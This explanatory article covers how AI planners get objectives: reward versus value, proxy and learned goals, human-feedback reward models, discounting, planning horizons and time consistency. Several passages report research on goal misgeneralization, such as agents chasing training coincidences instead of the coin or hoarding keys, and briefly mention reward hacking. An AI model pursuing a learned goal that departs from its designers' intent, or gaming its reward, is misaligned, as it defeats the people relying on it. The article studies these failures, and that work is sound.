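# Short-term and long-term objectives in artificial planners, and the problem of specifying them

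## What a planner maximises and where its objective comes from

In artificial intelligence, a planner is a system that chooses actions by predicting and comparing their consequences, or that acts as if it did because of its training. Route-finders, chess programs, warehouse robots and language-model agents that write software are all planners. Each needs an objective, a rule that ranks possible consequences from better to worse. Because consequences occur at different times, the objective must also specify how much a result next year counts relative to a result now.

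In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) calls the usual arrangement in AI the standard model, in which people define the objective and the machine does the rest. Other fields follow the same pattern. Control theorists minimise costs, operations researchers maximise rewards, and economists maximise utility or welfare. Russell traces the idea back to Aristotle's remark that we deliberate about means and not about ends. If people get the objective wrong, better planning doesn't help and may well make things worse.

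### A robot with a low battery

For example, a warehouse robot might start a shift of four time steps with a low battery. On each step it can deliver a parcel, which earns 1 point, or recharge, which earns nothing. A full charge lasts for the rest of the shift. Each time the robot delivers on a low battery, it has a 50% chance of going flat immediately afterwards, which leaves it stranded until the shift ends.

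The state is everything about the situation that bears on what happens next: here, the battery level and the number of steps left. An action is one of the choices open in a state. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state, such as "always deliver" or "recharge if low, then deliver". Reward is the score for one step, and the return is the total over time:

G = r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄

Most planners first multiply later rewards by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, so that rewards count for less the later they arrive. This example has no discounting, so the reward at every step counts in full. The value of a state is the expected return from that state onward under a given policy.

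"Always deliver" earns 1 point for certain, then a second with probability 1/2, a third with probability 1/4 and a fourth with probability 1/8, which makes 1.875 on average. "Recharge first" earns 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so recharging is the better opening move even though its immediate reward is lower. These totals are the values of the low-battery state under the two policies. They differ because value, unlike reward, depends on what the robot will do later.

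Value also depends on how the world works. If the battery survives a low-charge delivery nine times in ten, "always deliver" earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729, or about 3.44, and stopping to recharge becomes the worse choice. The Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Recycling Robot in Reinforcement Learning* shows the same change in a similar textbook problem, in which a robot collects empty cans. With the basic settings, the best policy is to search for cans when the charge is high and recharge when it is low. Setting a transition probability to 0.9 makes searching best in both states. In both examples the best policy changes while the objective stays the same, which is a reason to be careful about inferring a planner's objective from its behaviour.

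People easily confuse reward with value, and the mistake can be serious. A designer might correctly work out that a full battery is worth 3 points in future parcels, and therefore reward the robot with 3 points for every step it spends charging. The best policy is then to stay in the charger for the whole shift, which earns 12 points but delivers no parcels, while charging once and then delivering earns only 6. The designer's error was to treat a prediction of future reward as reward. In *Reward Learning*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, Van Roy (2025) calls this conflating reward with value, or equivalently conflating instrumental goals, wanted only as a means, with terminal goals, wanted for themselves.

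Few real tasks are small enough to solve on paper. Reinforcement learning instead finds a policy by trial and error. The system acts and receives a reward, and the training algorithm shifts the policy toward actions that led to more reward than usual. In supervised learning, every training example includes the correct answer, but here the system has only the reward to learn from. The robot has to try recharging and then complete some deliveries before training can make recharging more likely, and the algorithm has to credit those deliveries to the earlier, unrewarded decision to recharge. Engineers can switch the reward off after training and the robot will behave as before, so the reward is better thought of as something that shaped the policy than as something the policy contains.

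### True, proxy and learned objectives

People may mean three different things by "the planner's objective". The true objective is what the designers or users want, whether or not anybody has written it down. In the parcel example, they want the right parcels delivered intact, month after month, without anybody being run over in the aisle. The proxy objective is the stand-in that the planner receives, such as a point per parcel. The learned objective is whatever a trained system ends up pursuing, and it can differ from both.

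The goal a planner learns can differ from the proxy used to train it. Suppose a robot is trained to deliver parcels to a dock that always stands against the north wall. A robot that learned "take the parcel to the dock" would earn the same score as one that learned "take the parcel to the north wall", but the two would behave differently if the dock were moved. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states formally that two goals can produce indistinguishable behaviour during training and different behaviour outside it.

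Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced the effect in a video game called CoinRun. The agent earned 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else, and in training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters then placed the coin at random, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles competently, but it ran to the right-hand end and generally went straight past the coin. The reward was correct, but moving right had earned it just as well as seeking the coin during training, and was apparently easier to learn. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour, so a small change to training is enough if somebody knows in advance which coincidence to remove.

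Another of their games is closer to the subject of long-term goals. The agent was rewarded only for opening chests in a maze, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, though surplus keys earned no reward. The charging robot went wrong because its designer rewarded a means as if it were an end. The designers of this game didn't make that mistake, but training produced much the same result.

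Langosco and colleagues define a neural network's "goal" by its behaviour, without assuming that the network has desires. They compare how probable a run would be if it came from a system maximising some reward function with how probable it would be if it came from a policy with no such aim. If the run is more probable on average under the first assumption, yet earns low reward on the intended objective, the policy has misgeneralised its goal.

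An agent that competently pursues the wrong objective can do worse than an incompetent one. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at the start, and that learned to follow an expert partner who did know. When paired with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still followed and accumulated penalties, even though it could observe its past reward. It would usually have scored 0 or 1 by standing still or moving at random.

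Those are all single demonstrations. Brown and Young (2026) ran a more systematic study in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents in small mazes, each to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, and gave most of them a second round of training on another object. They then gave the agents pairs of objects, most of which they had never trained on, and recorded which one each agent reached first. Training had not specified an order of preference among these objects, but a single score per object for each agent correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of pairs held back from the fitting. Preferences from the first round of training also persisted after the second.

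Their agents generalised more by shape than by colour. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent trained to reach a yellow line favoured colour instead, choosing a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Both are toy settings, and the disagreement suggests that which stand-in a network learns depends on details nobody would think to specify.

Researchers tend to study these failures separately. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes reward hacking research as concerning a proxy reward that differs from the true one, and goal misgeneralisation research as concerning a deployed agent whose goals conflict with its training objective. The separation is useful because the remedies differ. A better proxy would not have helped the CoinRun agent, whose reward was already correct, and a robot that had perfectly learned the goal of maximising its parcel count could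 still deliver crushed parcels.

### Where proxies come from

The oldest kind of proxy is a score written by hand. Anyone can read and dispute it, but it covers only what its author thought of, and Van Roy points out that a complex environment may have infinitely many states, too many to score one by one. Hand-written scoring is still used in training on tasks with checkable answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and gives its typical uses as mathematics and code generation, where a program can run the code and check whether it passes.

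No program can check whether a summary is good, so for tasks like this developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which learns a scoring function from people's choices. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes the steps. Hired labellers first write examples of good answers, and a language model learns to imitate these examples. Labellers then compare several of the model's outputs for the same prompt and mark which they prefer. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) applied the last three steps to summaries of Reddit posts.

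The link between choices and scores is a short formula. If the reward model gives outputs A and B the scores R(A) and R(B), the predicted chance that a person picks A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

Equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of 1 point means about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a teaching text, gives practical reasons for not asking people to score every output. Collecting that much human judgement is costly, and the scores people assign directly are inconsistent, whereas it is easier to settle which of two answers is better. But the reward model only predicts labellers' choices, which are themselves a proxy for what people want.

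Written language is the newest source of objectives. In Constitutional AI, a method developed by Anthropic, people write down principles and a model gives the training feedback by checking outputs against them. The more familiar case is the instruction a user types to a language-model agent, a language model connected by software called scaffolding to tools such as a web browser, a memory and a command line. The model proposes a step, the scaffolding carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats, often for a great many steps, until the job is done or something stops it. The agent usually receives no reward while it works. The training scores have already shaped its policy, and the instruction now serves as the proxy objective for the job.

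An instruction has an advantage over a point count because a language model can interpret it using what it has learned about the task's purpose. A model told to clear a backlog of customer complaints by Friday may well recognise that closing them all unread would be unacceptable. But whether it acts on that depends on its learned objective, which comes from training on several proxies. Brown and Young list the usual training stages for frontier systems as text prediction, imitation of examples, human feedback, and then verifiable rewards. If their maze result carries over to language models, which is very uncertain, goals learned at an early stage could persist through the later ones. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of how such agents fail, notes that over a long run even a small difference between the intended and learned objectives can affect many later actions before anyone detects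 it. The review also finds that the experiments it cites on Constitutional AI do not establish that the method works for long tasks.

### Wiener's warning and the chess exception

The worry about proxies is older than any of these methods. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) urged people to make certain, before they start a machine, that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He compared machines to the magic in folk tales, which takes requests literally. He also gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner may go bankrupt making unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. The owner can measure daily output immediately, but he finds out only later whether anyone wants the bottles.

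Wiener was writing about machines that act too fast and too irrevocably for people to interfere effectively once they have started. Quotations often omit this condition. A crude objective does little harm if someone notices the problem in time to correct it. Russell, more pessimistic, sees very little chance of specifying objectives completely and correctly outside the laboratory, and would rather build machines that remain uncertain about what people want. Whether a rough objective is dangerous depends largely on how soon its errors appear, and errors in long-term objectives appear late.

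Chess is the standard example of a task without this problem. Van Roy defines the whole objective by assigning 1 to a winning position, −1 to a losing one, and 0 to every other. Protecting the queen matters only so far as it helps to win. The game-playing machines that Wiener described could not calculate to the end of the game, so they chose moves by weighted counts of features such as pieces won and mobility, which are proxies for winning. These proxies caused little trouble because finished games are plentiful and their results are beyond dispute. A learning program could review its past games and change the weights to fit the ones it had won, and in checkers such programs beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training.

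Wiener contrasted this with a machine that learns when to launch a nuclear war. Such a machine cannot learn from experience, because enough experience would probably destroy humanity. It would have to train on a war game, and if the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points but sacrifices everything else, including national survival. Most tasks worth giving to a planner are far less grim, but running a company or looking after a patient is more like the war than the chess, because there is no final position to score and a planner can rarely replay the same ten years with different weights.

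Anyone who builds a planner for such tasks therefore has to decide how much later outcomes should count relative to earlier ones, and how to specify an objective about later outcomes at all when the people writing it can only check what happens soon.

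## How much the future counts: discounting, horizons and look-ahead

The warehouse robot's shift lasted four steps, so its designer could add up the rewards. Many jobs have no fixed end, or one too distant to plan to. For these jobs, the designer needs a rule for turning an open-ended stream of rewards r₁, r₂, r₃, … into a single number, and three rules are standard.

A fixed-horizon total adds the first T rewards and stops there:

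G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

An objective that sums the first T rewards gives them all equal weight and excludes any that come later. If the horizon ends with a robot's shift, the robot has no reason under this objective to leave its battery charged for the next one.

A discounted sum never stops, but gives each reward less weight than the one before:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here γ (gamma) is the discount factor. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and at γ = 1 there is no discounting. In between, every reward counts, but its weight shrinks toward zero the further away it is. At γ = 0.9, a reward 100 steps away keeps less than 0.003% of its undiscounted weight.

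A long-run average divides the total by the number of steps, N, and lets that number grow without limit:

g = lim (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N) / N, as N → ∞

Under this rule, no finite stretch of time affects the score. A planner that wastes its first million steps and then performs perfectly scores as well as one that performs perfectly from the start.

### The effective horizon

Engineers often summarise a discount factor by its effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is the discounted value of receiving 1 point per step forever. That value is S = 1 + γ + γ² + …, where everything after the first term is γ times the whole series. So S = 1 + γS, which gives S = 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 the endless stream is worth the same as 10 undiscounted steps, and at γ = 0.99 the same as 100.

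The same number can be derived from risk. If a job has a chance of 1 − γ of ending after each step, the chance that it is still running k steps from now is γ^k, and it lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average. A planner that allows for this chance of ending will therefore act as if it discounted. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) lists unknown ending times among the usual reasons for discounting, along with a preference for earlier rewards and more stable learning. It also notes that under a constant γ the relative weight of two rewards depends only on the time between them, so the passage of time alone never reverses a choice. Other discount curves, such as hyperbolic discounting, generally lack this property.

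Suppose a planner can have 1 point now or 10 points after 50 steps. With a discount factor of γ, the later reward is worth 10 × γ⁵⁰ now. At γ = 0.9 that is about 0.05, so the planner takes the single point. At γ = 0.99 it is about 6.05, so the planner waits. The choice changes at about γ = 0.955, where 10 × γ⁵⁰ = 1.

The effective horizon at that flipping point is only about 22 steps, yet the planner will wait 50 steps for the prize. If the prize were 1,000 points, the flip would come near γ = 0.871, where the effective horizon is less than 8 steps. A large enough prize can therefore make up for the discount and affect the planner's choice even when it lies far beyond the effective horizon. A share γ^k of all the weight lies more than k steps away, and at the effective horizon that share is more than a third (35% at γ = 0.9, 37% at γ = 0.99).

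*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) points out two more problems with choosing γ. First, a small change can have a large effect. Raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant reward of 1 per step by over 10%, from 100 to about 111. Second, the meaning of γ depends on the length of a step, just as the meaning of an interest rate depends on its period. If a step is one minute, γ = 0.99 gives an effective horizon of 100 minutes. If an engineer makes the robot decide every 30 seconds and doesn't change γ, the horizon drops to 50 minutes. To keep the old objective, she has to raise γ to about 0.995.

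### Why some impatience can be necessary

A planner that gives future rewards full weight may never act. Suppose it can stop once, at any step n, for a reward of 1 − 1/n. The reward is 0 at step 1, 0.5 at step 2 and 0.9 at step 10. Waiting one more step always increases the reward, so an undiscounted planner has no best time to stop. If it always waits for the larger reward, it never stops and receives 0.

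With γ = 0.9, the discounted values of stopping at steps 1 to 5 are 0, 0.45, 0.54, 0.547 and 0.525, so the planner stops at step 4. In general, waiting from step n to step n + 1 is worthwhile only if

γ(1 − 1/(n + 1)) > 1 − 1/n, which simplifies to n² < 1/(1 − γ).

The best stopping time is therefore roughly the square root of the effective horizon. It is step 4 at γ = 0.9, step 10 or 11 (a tie) at γ = 0.99, and step 32 at γ = 0.999. A firm deadline would also solve the problem, since the planner would stop at the last step. Maximizing the long-run average would not, because a single payment averages to zero over endless steps, so the planner would have no reason to collect it.

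A practical version of this problem appeared in Samuel's 1959 paper *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, which described a program that stored the positions it had met together with their scores. Two kings against one is a win from almost any arrangement of the pieces. Once the program has stored all these arrangements as wins, every available move leads to a win, so the scores give it no basis for choosing a direct route over an aimless one.

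Samuel's remedy was to shrink the magnitude of a score slightly each time the program carried it back one ply (one move by one side). A distant win then scored a little lower than a near one, and a distant loss a little higher, so the program tried to win quickly when it was ahead and played for time when it was behind. Samuel reports that several early attempts at machine learning failed because he had not handled this "sense of direction" properly.

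Checkers gives no bonus for winning quickly, so discounting later wins served only to make the program finish games, and the discount had to be slight. At γ = 0.9 per ply, a certain win 40 plies away would be worth about 0.015 of an immediate win, so the program would choose a 2% chance of winning immediately instead.

### Discounting as a preference

Samuel used discounting to get a result he wanted anyway. Economists make the more ambitious argument that anyone with orderly preferences over an endless future must discount.

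Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, considered programmes that specify consumption in every period forever, and showed that a few simple postulates about their utility logically imply impatience, at least for broad classes of programmes. Continuity means that a slight change in a programme changes its utility only slightly, and sensitivity means that the first period can make a difference. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* writes out three more:

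- Non-complementarity: the ranking of options for the first period does not depend on what follows, and the ranking of futures does not depend on the first period.
- Stationarity: if two programmes share the same first period, deleting it and moving everything else forward by one period does not change which is better.
- Boundedness: some programme is at least as good as every other, and some programme is at least as bad.

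Impatience is easiest to derive when utility is a weighted sum. Stationarity then requires each period's weight to be the same multiple, β, of the weight before it. If β were 1 or more, a programme that was good in every period would have infinite utility, which would violate boundedness, so β must be less than 1. Impatience is not itself one of the postulates, but people who want to weigh all periods equally must give up at least one of them. Boundedness is the obvious candidate, since requiring every endless programme to have finite utility looks as much like a mathematical convenience as a principle about what matters.

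Pitis re-examined the argument as it applies to planners that act under uncertainty. Most earlier justifications assumed that outcomes were certain and that the objects of choice were streams of income or consumption. Pitis instead ranks "prospects", each a starting state together with a policy, and imposes seven axioms. Four are the standard ones for expected utility. Under the fifth, two policies that generate identical behaviour are equally good. The sixth, dynamic consistency, requires that the ranking of future plans stay the same before and after the planner takes an action. The seventh, horizon continuity, requires that the utility of following a plan for n steps and then switching to something else approach the utility of following it forever as n grows. The undiscounted stopping problem violates horizon continuity, because waiting n steps and then stopping gives a return close to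 1 for large n, whereas waiting forever gives 0.

From these axioms Pitis derives the following rule, in which U is utility, s the state and a the action:

U(s, a, then plan) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × expected U(next state, plan)

Pitis's formula adds the reward now to a discounted future, as usual, but its multiplier Γ can vary with the state and the action. Γ can even exceed 1 at some steps, as long as the weight on the future shrinks in the long run. Earlier derivations by Meyer and by Epstein kept the multiplier at or below 1 by requiring bounded utility for every imaginable sequence, including one action repeated forever. Pitis objects that many such sequences cannot happen, and that a chess program doesn't need to evaluate a game in which it plays e4 on every move.

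Some preferences satisfy all seven axioms but cannot be reproduced by any set of per-step rewards with a constant γ. In an example from Pitis, a walker follows a cliff forever on one of three parallel paths, and can jump down a level but never climb back. Staying on the high path has a utility of 50, the middle path 0 and the low path 100, with further values for routes that jump down along the way. If γ is 0.9 and the rewards fit the best available routes, the model values the high path at −30 and the middle path at −20, which reverses their order. The same reversal occurs at every γ below 1.

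Pitis also proves a more reassuring result. For any γ below 1, some reward function makes the best policy come out best and gives it the right value:

R(s, a) = U*(s, a) − γ × expected U*(next state)

where U* is utility under the best policy. At γ = 0 this reward is simply the long-term value of each action, and a planner that considered nothing but its next reward would behave perfectly. The designer of the charging robot also supplied value as if it were reward, but to a planner that added the rewards up, so it counted the same future parcels again and again. The catch is that somebody has to know the long-term values before writing the reward. The result also covers only the best policy, and real planners usually have to choose among imperfect ones, whose ranking can still come out backwards.

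So the axioms support some form of discounting, but not the single constant discount factor that most systems use. They also concern ideal preferences rather than actual choices. Pitis cites a 2002 review by Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, which found that the standard discounted model has "little empirical support" as a description of how people choose.

### Blackwell optimality and the average

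In many problems the exact discount factor γ stops mattering once it is high enough. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is best for every γ between some critical value and 1. When the choice is between 1 point now and 10 points after 50 steps, waiting is Blackwell optimal and the critical value is about 0.955. Every problem with finitely many states and actions has a Blackwell optimal policy.

In *Reward Tweaking*, Tessler and Mannor (2020) apply the idea to tasks of limited length, where a γ above the critical value gives policies that also maximise the undiscounted total reward. In their smallest example, going left earns 0.5 twice, and going right earns 0 and then 2. Going right earns more in total, and it also earns more after discounting if 2γ > 0.5 + 0.5γ, so the critical value is 1/3.

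The critical value is hard to know without first solving the problem. Tessler and Mannor also built a small grid in which the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches the far wall, but only 0.5 per step inside a puddle in the middle. The best route loses 6.5 points in total. When γ is below about 0.7, the agent settles in the puddle and loses 11. The stopping problem has no critical value, because the best stopping time keeps getting later as γ rises. The guarantee doesn't apply there because the problem has infinitely many states, one for each step at which the planner could still be waiting.

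Average reward doesn't use γ, which suits jobs with no natural beginning or end, such as routing network traffic. One argument is that discounting adds nothing to such jobs. Suppose an engineer calculates a policy's discounted return from every step and averages them over the long run. Each reward is counted once at full weight, once at weight γ, once at γ² and so on, for a total weight of 1/(1 − γ). The result is g/(1 − γ), where g is the policy's average reward, so policies rank in the same order as they do by average reward, whatever the value of γ.

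However, temporary gains and losses don't affect the long-run average. Suppose policies A and B both earn 1 point per step, but A also earns a one-off 100 points at the start. Their averages are equal, though A is better. Blackwell optimality ranks A above B, because A's discounted return is higher by 100 at every γ. But it still ranks a policy with a higher permanent rate above A, however small the difference. A policy that earned 1.01 points per step would beat A once 0.01/(1 − γ) exceeded 100, which happens when γ is above 0.9999. If a step is a day, that policy needs about 27 years to catch up, and a business might reasonably prefer the 100 points.

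### Discounting as a computational setting

Many engineers treat γ as a setting to adjust until training works, even when they want to maximize the undiscounted total reward. Distant rewards are noisy because many other events after the action also affect them. Moghimi and colleagues note that as γ approaches 1, the variance of the learning updates grows sharply and training becomes slow and unstable.

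Tessler and Mannor measured the effect of the discount factor γ on Hopper, a simulated robot that learns to hop. Each run lasted up to 1,000 steps, and they scored the finished policies without discounting. Training worked best at γ of about 0.99, an effective horizon of about 100 steps. Performance was worse at lower values because the robot was short-sighted, and at higher values because learning became unstable, even though the training objective was then closer to the one used for scoring.

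Tessler and Mannor's remedy, reward tweaking, keeps γ at a value where training is stable but changes the reward. Dividing each reward by its discount weight would cancel the discount exactly, but at γ = 0.9 this would multiply a reward at step 1,000 by about 10⁴⁶. They instead train a substitute reward on pairs of recorded runs, so that the run with the higher true total also gets the higher discounted sum. They do this with the same kind of comparison formula used to train reward models on human choices.

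At γ = 0.99 the robot's average score rose from about 3,200 to about 3,400, a modest gain of 6% over five training runs. The scores also varied more between runs as γ fell, because a good substitute reward became harder to learn. Still, the experiment shows that the γ in a training script can be weak evidence of how much anyone wanted the future to count.

### Limited look-ahead

A planner can neglect the future without discounting it. In the earlier choice between 1 point now and 10 points at step 50, a planner with γ = 1 that computes only 10 steps ahead takes the 1 point. Its objective gives the later prize full weight, but its search stops before reaching it. A planner with γ = 0.9 that computes all 50 steps makes the same choice. Searching as far as step 50 would make the undiscounted planner wait, but searching further would not change the discounting planner's choice.

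Planners limit their look-ahead because the number of possible futures multiplies with every step. Samuel estimated that exploring every path through a game of checkers would involve about 10⁴⁰ move choices. His program had about 30 seconds per move, so it searched a few plies ahead and scored the positions it reached with a weighted formula, in which the number of pieces on each side mattered most.

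Stopping at a fixed depth causes a mistake that chess programmers call the horizon effect. Suppose a program searches six plies ahead, and its trapped queen will be captured on the sixth. If the program gives up a pawn in a way that forces a reply, the loss of the queen moves to the eighth ply, beyond the search. The program compares losing a queen, worth 9 points by the usual count, with losing a pawn, worth 1, so it gives up the pawn. Two plies later the loss of the queen is back within the search, so the program gives up another pawn, and it ends up losing the queen as well.

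Samuel's program also played for time in lost positions, but its search had found the loss and gave it a reduced weight. Samuel varied the search depth to reduce errors at the edge of the search. The program looked at least three plies ahead in the opening and continued whenever a capture had just happened, was about to happen or was on offer, up to a maximum of 20 plies. This kept it from scoring a position in the middle of an exchange, though it could still miss slower threats just beyond the point where the search stopped.

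Outside games, planners often use a moving window. The planner finds the best sequence of actions for the next H steps, carries out only the first, observes what happened, then moves the window forward one step and plans again. Control engineers call this model predictive control. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes it as repeatedly solving a finite-horizon problem with an explicit model. Re-planning corrects for surprises, but the planner still can't see beyond the window. Re-planning can also bring back endless postponement. In the stopping problem, an undiscounted planner with a ten-step window always plans to stop at the end of the window. At the next step the end has moved, so the new plan is to stop one step later.

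The usual repair for short sight is to add an estimate of everything that comes after the window:

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(H−1) r_H + γ^H × V(state at the end of the window)

If V is exact, a window of one step is enough. The warehouse robot with a low battery and four steps left can compare its options this way. Recharging earns 0 and leads to a full battery with three steps left, which is worth 3. Delivering earns 1 and leads, half the time, to a low battery with three steps left, which is worth 2 under the best policy. The expected total for delivering is therefore 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, so recharging is better.

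Samuel's stored positions worked similarly. Each position's stored score summarised a three-ply search, so when the program met the position at the end of a new three-ply search, it was in effect looking six plies ahead. Storing the new score could extend this to nine. A planner can therefore act on consequences far beyond those it computes at the time, and its look-ahead depth is a poor guide to how distant those consequences are. But V is a prediction, and where it is too high the planner will head for states that are worse than predicted.

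### When a shorter horizon plans better

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that a planner that has to estimate from data how the world works may not do best with the true discount factor, even if it has unlimited computing power. They distinguish the evaluation discount factor, γ_eval, which is part of the problem and determines how good a policy is, from the planning discount factor, γ, which an engineer can choose freely.

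Their explanation is that more policies can be optimal when γ is higher. If the rewards are known and γ is 0, the only optimal policy (ties aside) is to take the largest immediate reward, however the world works. As γ rises, the set of policies that would be optimal in some possible world never loses a member, and it grows to include most policies. With 10 states and 2 actions there are 1,024 policies, and at a high enough γ at least 256 of them can be optimal. A planner with little data picks whichever policy looks best in its estimated model. The more candidates there are, the more likely it is that one looks best by chance, which statisticians call overfitting.

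With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the value lost by planning with γ in the estimated model is no more than

(γ_eval − γ)R / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + (2R / (1 − γ)²) × √(ln(2SAP/δ) / 2n)

where R is the largest possible reward, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, P is the number of policies that could be optimal, and n is the number of observations of each action in each state. The left-hand term is the cost of short sight, and it vanishes when γ equals γ_eval. The right-hand term is the cost of a faulty model. It shrinks with more data but grows quickly with γ: the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 100 at γ = 0.9 and 10,000 at γ = 0.99. The bound is too loose to predict actual losses, but it does explain why an intermediate γ might be best, and why the best γ should rise as data accumulates.

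Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 randomly generated problems with 10 states, 2 actions and γ_eval = 0.99. For each problem, they generated many data sets of 5, 10, 20 or 50 short runs and computed the best policy in the estimated model at various values of γ. The best planning γ rose with the amount of data, but on average stayed below about 0.65 even with 50 runs. These values are probably low partly because of the test problems. Every action in them leads at random to one of five states out of ten, so its effects fade within a few steps and a long horizon helps little.

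The same pattern appeared in a search algorithm with an accurate simulator, which estimates the value of moves by sampling possible futures. With 5,000 samples per decision, an intermediate search depth earned the most reward. The best depth was greater with 20,000 samples, and greater still with 100,000. Too few samples have the same effect as too little data, because the search tree becomes a poor model of what will happen.

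If the model is accurate and the calculation exact, the only benefit of a shorter horizon is less computation, and it may lose value. Jiang, Singh and Tewari analyse this case in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* and find that the possible loss depends on features of the rewards and of how states follow one another. Many systems have models that are more accurate in some situations than in others, so using one horizon for every state is a crude compromise. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proposes setting the horizon for each state according to how much model error builds up around it, and reports that this made policy learning significantly more efficient.

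### Four meanings of "horizon"

People use "horizon" for at least four quantities. The objective horizon is how far ahead outcomes count in the planner's objective. Look-ahead depth is how many steps the planner computes before it acts. The training horizon is the period over which an action can earn credit during training. Task length is how long the task lasts.

All four can differ in one system. In Tessler and Mannor's Hopper experiment, the task lasted up to 1,000 steps, and the score counted every step equally. During training at γ = 0.99, credit for an action faded over roughly 100 steps. The trained robot did not look ahead, because its network went straight from the current state to an action without simulating anything.

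Systems combine discounting, horizons and look-ahead in different ways. A heating controller might run for ten years but plan only an hour ahead, giving no weight to anything later. A chess program can search ten plies ahead even though its objective concerns only the end of the game, and its designers may have trained it on complete games. In myopic optimisation, the training horizon is a single step, however long the task is.

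Confusing these leads to bad inferences. A language-model agent might work on a piece of software for a whole day by choosing one sensible next step at a time, with no objective that extends past the current file. Conversely, a system that answers in one step may have learned to favour answers whose benefits come much later, if its training credited those benefits to the answer.

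## Combining objectives with different time scales

Most useful planners serve several objectives, often on different time scales. The owner of a warehouse wants parcels out today and also wants the robots to be working in five years. One obvious design scores each objective separately, with a low discount factor for the parcels and a high one for the robots, and adds the scores. Either objective alone produces consistent plans, but a planner that maximises the sum can abandon its plan even when it has learned nothing new.

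A planner is time-consistent if the plan it judges best now will still be best by its own judgment later, provided it learns nothing new. A single constant discount factor guarantees this, but most other ways of weighting future rewards do not.

### A plan that comes undone

Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give an example in which a person can buy a gym membership, for a reward of −1, or go home, for a reward of 0. A member can then exercise, for a reward of −16, and enjoy the benefits one step later, for a reward of +30, or can go home instead. The person uses hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward t steps away has weight 1/(1 + t).

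Before joining, the person values the full plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home. One step later, with the fee already paid, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person goes home even though nothing about the gym has changed.

The weight of the benefit relative to the effort changed. Exercise is worthwhile only if this ratio is above 16/30, or about 0.53. Before joining, the ratio is (1/3)/(1/2), or about 0.67, but at the gym door it is (1/2)/1, or 0.5. With a constant discount factor γ, the ratio is γ at every date, so no one joins and then quits. A person with γ above about 0.59 joins and exercises, and a person with a lower γ never joins.

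Behavioural scientists use the hyperbolic curve because people do reverse their preferences in this way. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) cites the finding that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but after 30 days would rather have $100 immediately than $110 a day later.

Skalse and Abate define three candidates for the best policy when a planner's preferences shift. A resolute planner sticks to the preferences it had at the start, so it joins and exercises. A naive planner makes the best plan at each step and assumes it will follow through, so it joins and then goes home, which is the worst outcome by its original standards. A sophisticated planner predicts its own later choice, so it never joins. With a constant discount factor, all three definitions describe the same policies.

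These reversals also make it harder to learn an objective by watching people, as inverse reinforcement learning does. Someone who pays for a gym and never goes may value fitness a great deal or hardly at all. Skalse and Abate prove that even unlimited observation may not show which. They consider people who choose better actions with higher probability, in tasks that are sure to end. In nearly every such task, for any reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour in the person but a different best policy for a planner with a constant γ. The exception is when the person's relative weight on the next step equals γ.

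### Which discount rules are consistent

Lattimore and Hutter let the discount weights depend on the planner's age. Write d(k, t) for the weight that the planner, at step k, gives to a reward at step t. They prove that the planner is time-consistent in every environment exactly when

d(k, t) = α_k × d(1, t) for every t from k onward

where α_k is a constant for each k. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't affect any choice, so the condition means that the relative weights of any two future dates never change.

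In most systems the weight depends only on the delay, so the planner uses the same curve at every step, shifted forward in time. Strotz showed in 1955 that such a curve is consistent only if the discount factor is constant, which follows from the condition above. The shift gives d(2, t + 1) = d(1, t), and consistency requires d(2, t + 1) = α₂ × d(1, t + 1). Each weight in the original curve is therefore the previous one divided by α₂, which is ordinary discounting with γ = 1/α₂.

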